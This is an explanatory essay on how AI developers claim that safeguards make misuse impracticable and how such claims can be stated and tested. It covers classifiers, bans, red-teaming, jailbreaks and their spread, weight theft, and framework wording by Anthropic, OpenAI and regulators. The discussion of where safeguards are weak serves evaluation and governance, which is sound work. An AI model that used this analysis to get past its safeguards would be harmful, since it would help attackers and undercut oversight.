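# Claims that safeguards make AI misuse impracticable: how they are made and tested

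## What it means to call misuse impracticable

Large AI models answer questions, write software and advise on laboratory work, and some of that help would also serve someone trying to build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers. Developers therefore add safeguards, which are measures that stop or hinder harmful use. Since 2025 several developers have released models that they say might be dangerous without safeguards, and have defended the releases by arguing that the safeguards make misuse impracticable. Misuse is impracticable if it remains possible in principle but a specified adversary either lacks the means or would have to spend more time, money or effort than it is worth.

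### The usual layers of safeguards

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer with the protections its authors expect leading companies to use. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated level. The developer starts with refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests. It also uses two classifiers, separate programs that sort text into harmful and harmless. One checks each request before it reaches the model, and the other checks the request and answer together before the user sees any of the answer. Both block what they classify as harmful and log the incident.

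Account bans target the user rather than individual messages. The hypothetical developer suspends, then warns, then bans users who keep sending suspicious requests, and in the worst cases a human reviewer reports them to the authorities. Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to return under a new name. These checks are strictly an access limit, meaning a restriction on who can use the model at all, but bans would have little effect without them. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, which are inputs that get harmful help from the model, and every 24 hours it retrains the model and the classifiers on the jailbreaks it has learned of.

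Developers stack these measures because none of them is reliable alone. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to but still at a relatively high rate. It describes "defence-in-depth", the use of several imperfect layers together, as a possible remedy. Stacking helps less if one trick can defeat several layers at once. Bans add a deterrent that a better filter does not, because finding a bypass (any method of getting harmful help despite the safeguards) usually takes many failed attempts, and each one risks a ban.

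Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the model on its own servers. Someone with a copy of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run it without classifiers or the risk of an account ban, and can train it not to refuse.

### Three claims that sound alike

A company that declares its model safe from misuse may mean that the model cannot be used to cause the harm, that a stated adversary lacks the means to bypass the safeguard, or that bypassing it is not worth the effort or expense. Evidence for one of these claims often does not support the others.

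To say that misuse is impossible is to make a claim about what the model can do. A developer can test this claim on a version of the model that it has trained to answer every request. If even that version gives no meaningful help towards the harm in question, the quality of the safeguards hardly matters. A single convincing demonstration of such help would refute the claim.

A claim about means needs a description of the adversary. Clymer and colleagues write theirs for a "novice actor", a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. A team of specialists could defeat the safeguard without refuting this claim. But if somebody finds a universal jailbreak, a reusable method that works on most harmful requests in a domain, a novice needs only a copy of it. The claim about novices therefore depends on what experts do with their discoveries. That is why the hypothetical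 developer watches black markets and buys any jailbreak whose price falls to a level that a novice might pay.

The third claim is that an adversary could get past the safeguards but would gain nothing by doing so. Clymer and colleagues point out that in a clear case, experts might easily judge that jailbreaking would take a user more time than the model's answers would save. Suppose the model would save a novice 100 hours of work, but finding a bypass takes 150. The novice does better without the model. If someone then posts a working bypass online that takes one hour to obtain, using the model saves the novice 99 hours, and the claim is now false even though neither the model nor the safeguard has changed. The claim also assumes that adversaries count hours the way the analyst does, but someone who enjoys the challenge or overrates the model may not.

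The statement "Our testers could not break it" supports, at best, the claim that people no more capable than the testers could not break it either, but listeners tend to take it to mean that no one could.

### Why developers changed their argument in 2025

Until 2025 developers mostly argued that catastrophic misuse of their models was impossible. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, wrote in 2024 that the "cleanest argument" against a catastrophe from the models of the day was probably that they lacked the capability. The company added that it would need new tools once it could no longer rule the capability out. Under its release policy at that time, it first ran early-warning tests for each dangerous field. If a model did not trigger them, the company could use the result to argue that the model was too weak to need special protection. If the model did trigger them, the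 company had to meet a set of specified safeguards before deployment.

Between May and August 2025, four companies switched from arguing that their models lacked dangerous capabilities to arguing that safeguards prevented misuse. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a summer 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, lists the models: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May) and Opus 4.1 (August), OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent (July) and GPT-5 (August), Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August), and xAI's Grok 4 (released in July, though xAI did not describe it as needing safeguards until August). The companies said these models might substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. They had said the opposite about the previous generation, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

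The reason was test results, in which leading models were by then outscoring almost all expert virologists on questions from the experts' own specialties. Such scores make it very hard to argue that a novice with a model could not make a weapon, though they do not prove that the novice could, because answering questions is not the same as succeeding in a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues write that companies added safeguards because testing before release "could not rule out" meaningful help to novices. Clymer and colleagues start from a stronger case, in which tests have confirmed the dangerous ability, and conclude that an "inability safety case" is then no longer available. In both cases, the developer can no longer argue that the model lacks the ability. But if tests have merely failed to rule the ability out, the danger may be smaller than the developer fears.

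The AI Lab Watch post questions whether the old argument was ever sound, arguing that the companies had not shown that the earlier models lacked the ability. On the new argument, which relies on safeguards, it says that OpenAI and especially Anthropic gave decent evidence that their safeguards were robust, though not a full safety case. It found almost no information about safeguards in Google DeepMind's report.

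The change made safeguard failures more serious. While developers believed that a model could not help with a weapon, it was merely embarrassing if someone got past its refusals. Once developers rely on safeguards to argue that a release is safe, a failure undermines that argument.

### Work factor, and how testers rate a safe

Security engineers compare the effort needed to defeat a protection, called the work factor, with the resources of the likely attacker. For example, a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities. A person typing one guess every five seconds would need about 26 days of continuous typing to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second. The password is adequate against only the first attacker, so a work factor means little unless the attacker is specified.

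Burglary safes are the everyday example. Blaze (2004) explains in *Safecracking for the computer scientist* that safes differ in how long an opening would take, what resources it would need and what evidence it would leave. Nobody in the trade claims that a safe cannot be opened. The best ratings from Underwriters Laboratories, an American testing body, are for 15, 30 and 60 minutes. One container can carry several ratings. NAVFAC, the US Navy's engineering command, lists the government's Class 5 filing cabinet as resisting surreptitious entry, which leaves no trace, for 20 man-hours; covert entry, which leaves traces that only an inspection might find, for 30 man-minutes; and forced entry for 10 man-minutes, which is tolerable if a guard will hear the drilling.

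Testers get these numbers under conditions that favor the attacker, who has the best commercial tools and works in a laboratory. In the field, even a container with a forced-entry rating of zero minutes may take an hour or longer to open. Blaze says the rating is still not a guaranteed minimum, because a tool or technique unknown at the time of the test could cut the time substantially.

Ratings for AI safeguards, such as the hours that skilled testers needed to find a jailbreak, have that weakness and two more. First, testers can estimate drilling time by fairly simple procedures because the physical properties of steel are well understood, but nobody has comparable knowledge of how a language model will respond to an input it has not seen before. Second, a burglar must drill through each new safe, whereas a jailbreak can be copied without repeating the work. Detection also helps less with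 AI than with safes, because a developer that spots a bypass in its logs can ban the user but cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

Computer-security researchers borrowed the idea of work factor from physical security in 1975, but warned that it often does not apply to computers. It suits protections such as passwords, which an attacker can defeat by systematically trying possibilities. Many other protections have no such list to work through, so the attacker has to wait for a hardware fault or search for a mistake in the implementation, and it is very hard to estimate reliably how long that will take. Jailbreaking is a search of this kind. Testers can usefully record how long their own search took, but someone else may start in a different place and take more or less time.

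### Why cryptography is a poor comparison

Cryptographers also protect things by making attacks require too many resources, and they do it well enough that people are often assured an attack would take longer than the age of the universe. AI safeguards don't justify the same confidence, because the difficulty of getting past them has a different source.

*Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, by Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, ranks the grounds for calling a system secure. The strongest is unconditional security, where even an attacker with unlimited computing power lacks the information needed to succeed. Provable security is next, where breaking the system is essentially as hard as solving a well-known mathematical problem, such as finding the factors of a very large number. The proof depends on the belief that the problem is hard, but mathematicians have worked on such problems in public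 for a long time. Computational security requires no such proof, but the system must be well studied and the best known attack must exceed the adversary's resources by a comfortable margin. Ad hoc security, the least satisfying, rests on any convincing argument that a successful attack would need more resources than the adversary has. Such claims "generally remain questionable and unforeseen attacks remain a threat".

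AI safeguards belong in the ad hoc class. No theorem ties the defeat of a classifier to a hard problem, and the case for a safeguard rests on the failure, or the expense, of the attacks that people have tried so far. A little notation helps to show what such evidence can establish. Let *W* be the least effort that any possible attack needs, and let *H(t)* be the least effort among the attacks known at time *t*, which Menezes and colleagues call the historical work factor. Then

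*W* ≤ *H(t)*,

and for a system that stays the same, *H(t)* can only fall as people learn. Testing measures *H(t)*. A safety claim that is meant to last needs a floor under *W*, and testing alone cannot supply one. Cryptographers usually cannot prove such a floor either. What they have is decades of work by many people on the same few problems, and confidence in a computational or ad hoc claim does grow with careful study.

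A developer that retrains its classifiers daily can make a known attack stop working and so raise *H(t)* again, which the designer of a published cipher cannot easily do. This advantage is smaller than it seems, because the retrained system is slightly different from the one tested in earlier months. Bengio and colleagues also describe a "cat and mouse" game in which developers patch and attackers consistently find something new. Katz and Lindell, in *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, describe a similar pattern in ciphers before the modern period, when designers judged a scheme by its complexity or cleverness and every such scheme was eventually broken.

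One definition from cryptography calls a scheme secure if no adversary "of a specified power can achieve a specified break". It limits the adversary's resources but assumes nothing about how the adversary will use them, since nobody can foresee every strategy. Even a scheme with a security proof can be broken if the definition omits something attackers can exploit. Attackers recovered keys from smart cards running provably secure encryption by measuring the cards' power consumption, which the definition had not considered. AI developers have no such proofs, but they can state which adversary they mean and what counts as a break.

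### The four premises

A claim that AI misuse is impracticable rests on four premises about who the adversary is, which routes to harm exist, how much time, money or effort a bypass takes, and what the adversary could do instead. A jeweller who thinks a 30-minute safe is good enough relies on the same kinds of premises. She assumes that the burglar will bring ordinary tools, not explosives, and that he will attack the door, which on many wall safes is the only side with hardened material because the makers count on the wall to protect the rest. She trusts the 30-minute rating, and she may be assuming that the shop across the road, with a worse safe, is an easier target. If any of these assumptions is wrong, she may lose the jewels, even though the safe may perform as rated.

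Whether misuse is impracticable depends largely on who is attempting it. A state could easily afford a bypass that would exhaust a novice's budget. The companies' 2025 claims were about extremists.

The easiest premise to leave unstated is that the argument covers every route to misuse. In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues have to assert outright that the model poses no risk in the relevant class except by helping novices along one particular pathway. If that is false, even careful measurements of that pathway don't show how much risk the others pose. Theft of the model's weights is another route, and classifiers on a company's servers, however good, can't prevent misuse of a stolen copy.

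Of the premises, testers can most directly measure how difficult a bypass is, within the limits described above. The result applies to a real attack only if the safeguards tested are the ones running that day, which outsiders can seldom check. The AI Lab Watch post judged some companies' protections adequate if switched on, but could not tell whether they were on all the time.

How much a model adds to the risk of misuse is measured as uplift, the increase in an adversary's chance of causing harm over what they could do without the model. Clymer and colleagues estimate the risk in a world without the model and subtract it from the risk with the safeguarded model in use. The more a person can learn from textbooks, search engines and rival models, the smaller this difference. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, matter most here, and Bengio and colleagues put the best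 of them less than a year behind the best closed models in early 2026. A developer's claim can therefore become easier to defend because the alternatives have become more dangerous. Bengio and colleagues note that judging each release only by what it adds can miss small increases that accumulate into a large one, even though every developer may have been right that its own model made little difference.

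## Write the claim so that it can be tested

Outsiders can check the premises behind a safeguard claim only if the developer states them in the claim. The developer therefore needs to name the adversary, the harm, the route by which the model would contribute to it, the level of risk that remains, the period the claim covers and how confident the developer is. Testers can then agree, before they start, on what result would prove the claim wrong. If any of the six is missing, the developer can fill it in afterwards to suit the result.

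### The six elements

Testers need a description of the adversary's skill, budget and time to know whom to recruit. The description can also determine whether a developer meets its own standard. In May 2025, just before Anthropic had to meet its standard for protecting model weights against theft, it amended a footnote about which attackers the standard covered. The old wording explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new wording excluded sophisticated insiders in general, as well as state-compromised ones. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* presumes that Anthropic could not have met the old version. That is a guess about motive, but the same security measures might fail the old wording and pass the new one.

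Harm is harder to test, because nobody can run an experiment that causes a pandemic. A developer has to name both the outcome it fears and an earlier sign that testers can observe, such as correct answers to a fixed list of forbidden questions. How many answers count as a failure depends on a theory of how the harm would happen. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for its most capable model, OpenAI hypothesises that an attacker would need repeated, tailored help over many steps to cause harm with biological weapons. It therefore worries less about a single response that gets past one layer of defence. If that hypothesis is right, extracting one forbidden answer does not refute the claim, but it may do so if a single answer can remove the attacker's main obstacle.

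The developer must also name the route to misuse, which might be an ordinary account, a trusted user's hijacked account or theft of the weights. A claim that "the model's safeguards prevent misuse" could refer to any or all of these, and a red team hired to find jailbreaks will not test whether the weights can be stolen.

Developers can state the level of risk as how hard the safeguards are to bypass, in hours or dollars, or as how likely the harm remains with the safeguards in place. These are easy to confuse, but the likelihood of harm also depends on how many people try and what else they could use. A full safety case converts the difficulty of a bypass into a likelihood of harm. If the level is a change in risk, the developer must also give a baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does this when it defines a model that could help a well-funded team develop a new weapon,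 using as its baseline a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Because the year is fixed, the small increases that Bengio and colleagues warn about accumulate in the comparison instead of being left out.

The period is how long the developer stands by the claim, along with any event that would end it sooner. If a claim states no period, the developer can answer a successful attack by pointing out that it has since changed the safeguards.

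Confidence is separate from the level of risk. A developer might believe that fewer than one novice in a hundred would get past the safeguards, and be only 70% sure of it. Few developers give such a figure, but some express their confidence in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) splits its argument about misaligned models, meaning models that pursue goals their makers did not intend, into eight claims. One is that the company has considered enough of the possible threats, an assumption that claims of this kind usually leave unstated. The report gives several of the eight a likelihood, from "very unlikely" to "somewhat likely". Two readers may still attach different percentages to "somewhat likely" unless the author defines it.

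### What Anthropic and OpenAI have written

The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. For chemical and biological weapons that already exist, it recommends that a frontier developer make a "strong argument" that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm, either by using its products or by stealing the weights. Anthropic thinks this will probably require a strong case that the safeguards are "difficult to reliably, sustainably circumvent via jailbreaking". Because of the words "reliably" and "sustainably", a jailbreak that works once and then stops working would not count against the developer.

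The equivalent phrase in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is "sufficiently minimized". OpenAI commits not to deploy a model with High capability in a dangerous field until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while Critical capability could open unprecedented ones. At the Critical level, the requirement also applies during development. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first model it had put there, and said it believed the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm".

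The table sets out three public claims by the six elements.

| Element | Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI, known biological threats, Astra | OpenAI, cyberattacks, Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary | Individuals and relatively small teams with a basic technical background, such as a science degree. Unsaid: budget and time | Mainly novices; OpenAI also considers lone actors, groups, states and insiders. Unsaid: budget and time | Well-resourced actors and smaller operations. Unsaid: what either can spend |
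| Harm | Catastrophic harm. Unsaid: number of casualties | Severe harm from a known pathogen, studied through three scenarios. Unsaid: the scenarios, which OpenAI keeps private for safety | A self-spreading attack on widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a multibillion-dollar intrusion into finance |
| Route | Use of the products; theft of the weights | Persistent questioning about biology that has both peaceful and harmful uses | Use of Astra, including tasks split across accounts and hijacked trusted accounts |
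| Level of risk | Not "significantly more likely". Unsaid: any figure | "Sufficiently minimized", through "meaningful friction". Unsaid: any figure | "Sufficiently minimized"; universal jailbreaks should take "considerable time and effort". Unsaid: any figure |
| Period | Continuous, with a public report every three to six months. Unsaid: what would end the claim early | Testing continues after release. Unsaid: an end date or a condition that would end the claim | As for biology |
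| Confidence | Expects to meet the standard but "cannot make guarantees". Unsaid: a probability | Leadership judged the safeguards sufficient. Unsaid: a probability | OpenAI "believes" the standard met. Unsaid: a probability |

There are good reasons for some of the gaps. Anthropic's policy describes the general form of the argument, and the company argues the case for particular models in its Risk Reports. For Astra, OpenAI has published a summary of an internal Safeguards Report, without details that might help attackers. But stating the level of risk would not compromise safety, and all three claims are vaguest about it. Suppose a red team finds a universal jailbreak after 40 hours of work. One reader could say this took considerable time and effort, while another could disagree because 40 hours is only a working week. Neither could use OpenAI's wording to show that the other is wrong.

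OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests on its cyber jailbreak tests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This supports the statement in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is "significantly more robust than its predecessors", but it does not support a claim about any adversary. OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier models, which tends to lower the older scores, although half of the prompts were written by a separate attacker that had played no part in training. OpenAI also ran the test without its classifiers, so the full system should do better. A persistent attacker, however, will try more than one prompt. If each attempt succeeded independently 8.5% of the time, eight attempts would give a better than even chance of success, because 1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51. Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows that a refusal rate is weak evidence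 of difficulty unless the number of attempts is also specified.

Anthropic's wording has a different gap, between what it recommends and what it promises. For known weapons, the company says it expects to meet its own recommendation continuously. For new weapons, it recommends a much higher standard, at which even a team with millions of dollars and recent graduates of top doctoral programmes would be unlikely to jailbreak the model reliably. It plans to apply protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of request, and to share policy ideas with governments, but does not say in that plan that it expects to reach the higher standard.

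The level can also change in response to competitors. Until February 2026, Anthropic was committed to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level regardless of what other developers did. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and explains that if a careful company paused alone, the least careful ones could set the pace. OpenAI may relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, it must confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk will not meaningfully rise, and it must remain more protective than the rival. In its 2025 framework, as quoted in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, Google DeepMind calls its measures recommendations for the industry collectively and warns that whether it adopts them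 may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

These clauses are defensible as policy, since one company's restraint achieves less if the same help is available from a competitor. But they make claims harder to interpret, because a company could write "we judged the release acceptable" whether it found the risk low or found it little higher than its competitors had already made it. Anthropic partly addresses this by promising to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms. It also requires its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, to approve any risk report in which the comparison with competitors plays a major role.

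Google DeepMind disclosed so little about safeguards in its report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that a column for the company would have been mostly blank in 2025.

Anthropic has written at least one goal with most of the missing pieces. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in February 2026 the company gave itself until 1 January 2027 to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks of its chemical and biological classifiers. The method had to match or exceed the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report jailbreaks. The company also said in advance that its evidence would be a report comparing the two sets of findings, and that it had "moderate confidence" of success. It declared the goal met on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties that ran from April to September. The goal concerns the quality of testing rather than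 the risk to the public, and Anthropic judged the result itself, but someone with access to both sets of findings could check that judgement.

OpenAI may change or drop the phrase "sufficiently minimized." Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework after Astra neared the Critical threshold. OpenAI still used the phrase when it released Astra in September.

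### The UK institute's procedure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* gives developers a five-step procedure. The institute is a government body that tests models and safeguards before and after release, and it consulted developers when writing the principles. Applying the steps to Astra shows which parts of the public claim are complete and which lack detail.

The developer begins by stating what the safeguards must achieve. The institute suggests turning existing rules into requirements, so that a usage policy forbidding malicious cyberattacks becomes a requirement that the safeguards prevent users from carrying them out with the model. Read literally, that requirement would fail if a single user succeeded, which is presumably why the institute also recommends specifying the threat actors and any assumptions. OpenAI has taken the first step for Astra, whose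 safeguards "must robustly prevent malicious actors" from using the model to exploit unknown flaws in hardened critical systems or to attack hardened targets from start to finish. But OpenAI uses the word "robustly" where it should specify how difficult this misuse must be.

The developer then lists the planned safeguards in three groups. System safeguards stop a person who has access from getting harmful behaviour, access safeguards keep dangerous people from gaining access, and maintenance safeguards keep the others effective over time. Astra's system safeguards are refusals and monitors, its access safeguard is a vetting programme for users who need advanced security work, and its maintenance safeguards are repeated testing and a round-the-clock response team. The institute's document does not cover protection against theft of the model, so a developer that follows it fully still needs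 a separate argument about stolen weights.

The third step is to gather evidence from red teams, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks. The institute wants third parties either to collect some of this evidence or to assess what the developer has collected. The evidence has to match the adversary described in the requirement, so the conditions of a test matter as much as its result. For example, OpenAI told outside red teams which stage of the defences had blocked them, which an ordinary user would not learn. Failing despite this feedback is stronger evidence of difficulty than failing through an ordinary account, while succeeding with it is weaker evidence that a novice could do the same.

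Developers then plan how to reassess the claim, because new jailbreaks can defeat safeguards that were adequate at release. Anthropic has the firmer public schedule, with reports every three to six months and extra analyses for significantly more capable models. OpenAI has promised to keep testing Astra and to respond rapidly to new findings, but it has not set a date for making its case again. Besides a schedule, a plan should list the events that would require a new argument, because a company might patch a serious jailbreak within hours but leave its published argument out of date for months.

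Finally, the developer decides whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim. The institute encourages it to show the justification to outsiders and to publish a redacted version. The institute does not set a threshold for this decision. Its procedure relies on the developer having written one into the requirement in the first step, before anyone saw the results. Without a threshold, the decision depends on whether the people making it feel satisfied.

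### What regulators require

Regulators have mostly taken the same approach as the institute. They require or advise developers to justify a release, and let developers decide how difficult misuse must be.

The EU does the most to shape the justification. Its AI Act obliges the makers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) offers a voluntary way to show compliance. A company that signs the code's safety chapter must define in advance the criteria by which it will accept or reject a risk. It must add a safety margin for errors in its tests and weaknesses in its safeguards, and it may go ahead only if the risk is acceptable by those criteria. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless its model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it has searched and found nobody suitable.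 The company still writes the criteria, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to reject its argument. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order changes and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The US federal government's contribution is advice. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued draft guidance, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, with a second version in January 2025. It recommends that developers work out who might misuse a model and how, and manage that risk before deploying the model. NIST sets no threshold and does not check whether developers follow the guidance.

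California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law fixes one of the six elements by defining a catastrophic risk as one of contributing materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers choose their own thresholds and safeguards. They need not use outside evaluators, but must disclose the extent to which they used them. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. A developer that follows a weak framework is in a better legal position than one that breaks a strict framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. Illinois' SB 315 adds audits from 2028. Those audits can identify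 a lenient framework only if auditors may question the framework itself, as well as whether the company follows it.

Companies have responded with additional documents. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate framework explaining how its practices align with the California law and the EU code. OpenAI notes in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its older Preparedness Framework may use different definitions of catastrophic risk and does not depend on the legal thresholds for computing power. The claim that a model "complies with our framework" is therefore ambiguous unless it names the framework. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi relays the policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker compliance framework alongside its main policy.

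Regulators could set a number themselves, such as 500 hours of expert effort. The argument for this is that developers may differ greatly over what good risk assessment is, as Anthropic concedes in its policy. The argument against it is that the science is immature. Anthropic writes in the same policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which safeguards will suffice. A fixed number could also become obsolete or tempt developers to build for the test. As a compromise, regulators could require each developer to publish its own number before testing begins, which would leave room for the science to change and still make it possible for a claim to fail.

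### Developers judge their own safeguards

The people who decide whether the safeguards are sufficient work for the company that wants to sell the model. At OpenAI, an internal group of safety leaders reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a designated officer make the final determination. A finding that the safeguards are inadequate means delay, more spending and perhaps a lost lead, so vague wording in the claim makes it easier for even honest reviewers to set aside their doubts. When Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy, it disclosed that some of its tests of dangerous capabilities had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The company itself also judged that this lapse posed minimal risk.

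Companies sometimes put safety first despite commercial pressure. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. In November 2026, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks for safety and security work. These costly decisions are evidence against the cynical view that self-assessment is only for show. But they were voluntary, so a company could decide differently next time without breaking any promise.

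Developers' main reply is to bring in outsiders. Anthropic has unusually specific rules for external reviewers. Neither the reviewing organisation nor the people who do the work may have a financial interest in Anthropic, and those people must not have close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. They see the report almost unredacted and may publish whatever they conclude, except for confidential details. A commercial red-teaming firm whose only customers are AI developers would be a poor reviewer by these standards, however skilled its testers. OpenAI's outside testing of Astra included four private organisations that have longstanding relationships with OpenAI. Their familiarity with the system probably makes them better at finding jailbreaks, but repeat business also gives them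 a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

The weakness in Anthropic's arrangement is that full external review is rarely compulsory. The company must obtain one only if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the company has cut so much from the public version that readers cannot judge the conclusions. A model that could help a novice build a biological weapon, but could not replace Anthropic's researchers, would not trigger the requirement. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for a review at any time, which partly fills the gap. In a separate check, roughly once a year, a third party examines whether the company followed its procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

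Readers can learn things from an outside review that they could not learn from the developer alone. thezvi's post summarises one case in which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, questioned the methodology of a risk report but affirmed that the risk was low. But reviewers need time and access, which the developer usually controls. When the UK institute examined how well humans could monitor Astra's reasoning, limited testing time reduced the depth of its analysis, and it could not complete its tests of the model acting as an agent.

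Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for legislation that, according to Mathur, would require testing by government agencies or licensed third parties, give evaluators access like that of employees, and let regulators block a release. The person who writes a claim would then no longer be the person who accepts it. The claim would still need to be precise, because an independent judge without a stated standard also has to rely on impressions.

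### One claim, rewritten

OpenAI wants attackers to need "considerable time and effort" to discover a universal jailbreak. That aim is sensible, but no test result could contradict it. A testable claim about biological misuse by novices might read as follows (all the numbers are invented):

> This claim covers a person with a biology degree, no experience working with dangerous pathogens, an ordinary account, $5,000 and 200 hours. For 90 days after release, such a person has less than a 10% chance of getting correct answers to more than half of a sealed list of forbidden questions about known pathogens. The developer will make this claim only if testing supports it at the 95% level. The claim lapses at once if a bypass that gets that many correct answers becomes usable by such a person within these limits.

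The sealed list is a proxy for the harm, so independent experts would have to choose questions whose answers would help someone cause it. The claim covers only misuse through an ordinary account, not through stolen weights. Under the last sentence, the claim no longer applies if someone posts a working jailbreak online.

A developer could test this by hiring people who fit the description and paying them well for success. If the true chance of success were *p*, and the testers worked independently, the probability that all *n* of them would fail is

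(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

For *p* = 10%, this falls below 5% at *n* = 29. So if 29 testers all fail, either the claim is true or the developer got a lucky result that had less than a one in twenty chance of happening. If one tester succeeds, the developer needs 46 testers in total, with no other successes, to meet the same standard. The developer should commit to one of these designs before testing, because adding testers until the results look good weakens the test.

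By the same formula, stronger claims need much more testing. To support a limit of 1% rather than 10%, the developer would need 299 testers who all fail. At 200 hours each, that is 59,800 hours of work, compared with 5,800 for the 10% limit. Few companies will pay for that, and by the end many of the testers would have worked against safeguards that had already changed. A developer can instead hire a few experts, give them more information than a novice would have, and argue that novices would do worse. This is cheaper and often sensible, but it replaces a measurement with an argument about how experts compare with novices, and the claim should include that argument.

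## Describe the adversary's skills, money and motives

The usefulness of a claim about a biology graduate with $5,000 and 200 hours depends on how well it describes the graduate. If she also has a friend who breaks AI safeguards for a living, the failure of 29 testers without such a friend is little evidence that she would fail. The developer therefore has to decide whom the claim covers and have reasons that an outsider could check.

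### How to draw up a profile

To write an adversary profile, the developer first asks who has tried or wanted to cause the harm, then records what such people know, what they can spend, how long they persist, whether they have help, and what motivates them. Knowledge of the weapon and skill at defeating safeguards need separate entries because a person can have one without the other. The word "novice" could describe a microbiologist who doesn't know how to get past a classifier or a skilled jailbreaker who, like most, could not grow bacteria.

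Clymer and colleagues also specify a minimum effort for their novice with $30,000, whom they call a "lone wolf". They count an "attempt" only if he spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm, and their risk estimate assumes that nobody succeeds faster. That assumption seems reasonable for a biological weapon but is more doubtful for a cyberattack. They acknowledge that their kind of argument is hard to make when a few requests could cause significant harm.

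*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five levels. The study is about theft of model weights, but its levels are useful for other attacks because each specifies a number of people, a length of time and a budget.

| Level | Typical attacker | People | Time | Budget for one operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
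| 1 | Amateur | One person broadly capable in computer security | Several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for an easy opportunity | One such person, with their own tools | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency on a routine operation | About 100, with varied skills | A year | Up to $10 million |
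| 5 | Leading state agency on a top priority | About 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The $30,000 novice does not fit on this ladder. His budget puts him between levels 2 and 3, but he may know less about computers than the amateur at level 1. How dangerous he is depends largely on whether he can use the money to hire someone skilled or buy a finished bypass, so a profile that includes a budget should also describe what the adversary can buy with it.

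Developers have a reason to assume a weak adversary. Anderson (2001), in *Why Information Security is Hard*, argued that protection often fails because the people responsible for it do not bear the loss. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong or refund the money. In Britain the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible, and British banks became careless and suffered more fraud even though they spent more on security. An AI company would likewise bear only part of the harm from an attack planned with its model. Any particular adversary profile may be honest, but someone with no stake in the release ought to check it.

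Anderson also gave a reason not to dismiss adversaries who have little time. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a system has a million flaws, each of which takes an average of a billion hours of searching to find. An attacker who searches for 1,000 hours will find about one. A defender who searches for 10 million hours will find and fix about 10,000, but there is only about a 1% chance that the attacker's flaw is among them, even though the defender has done 10,000 times as much work. This calculation treats every flaw as separate, so AI developers can do better if retraining on one jailbreak also blocks many similar ones. How much better has to be measured, and it probably differs from one safeguard to another.

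### When an attack pays

Economists would expect an attacker to go ahead if

*pV* > *C* + *qF*,

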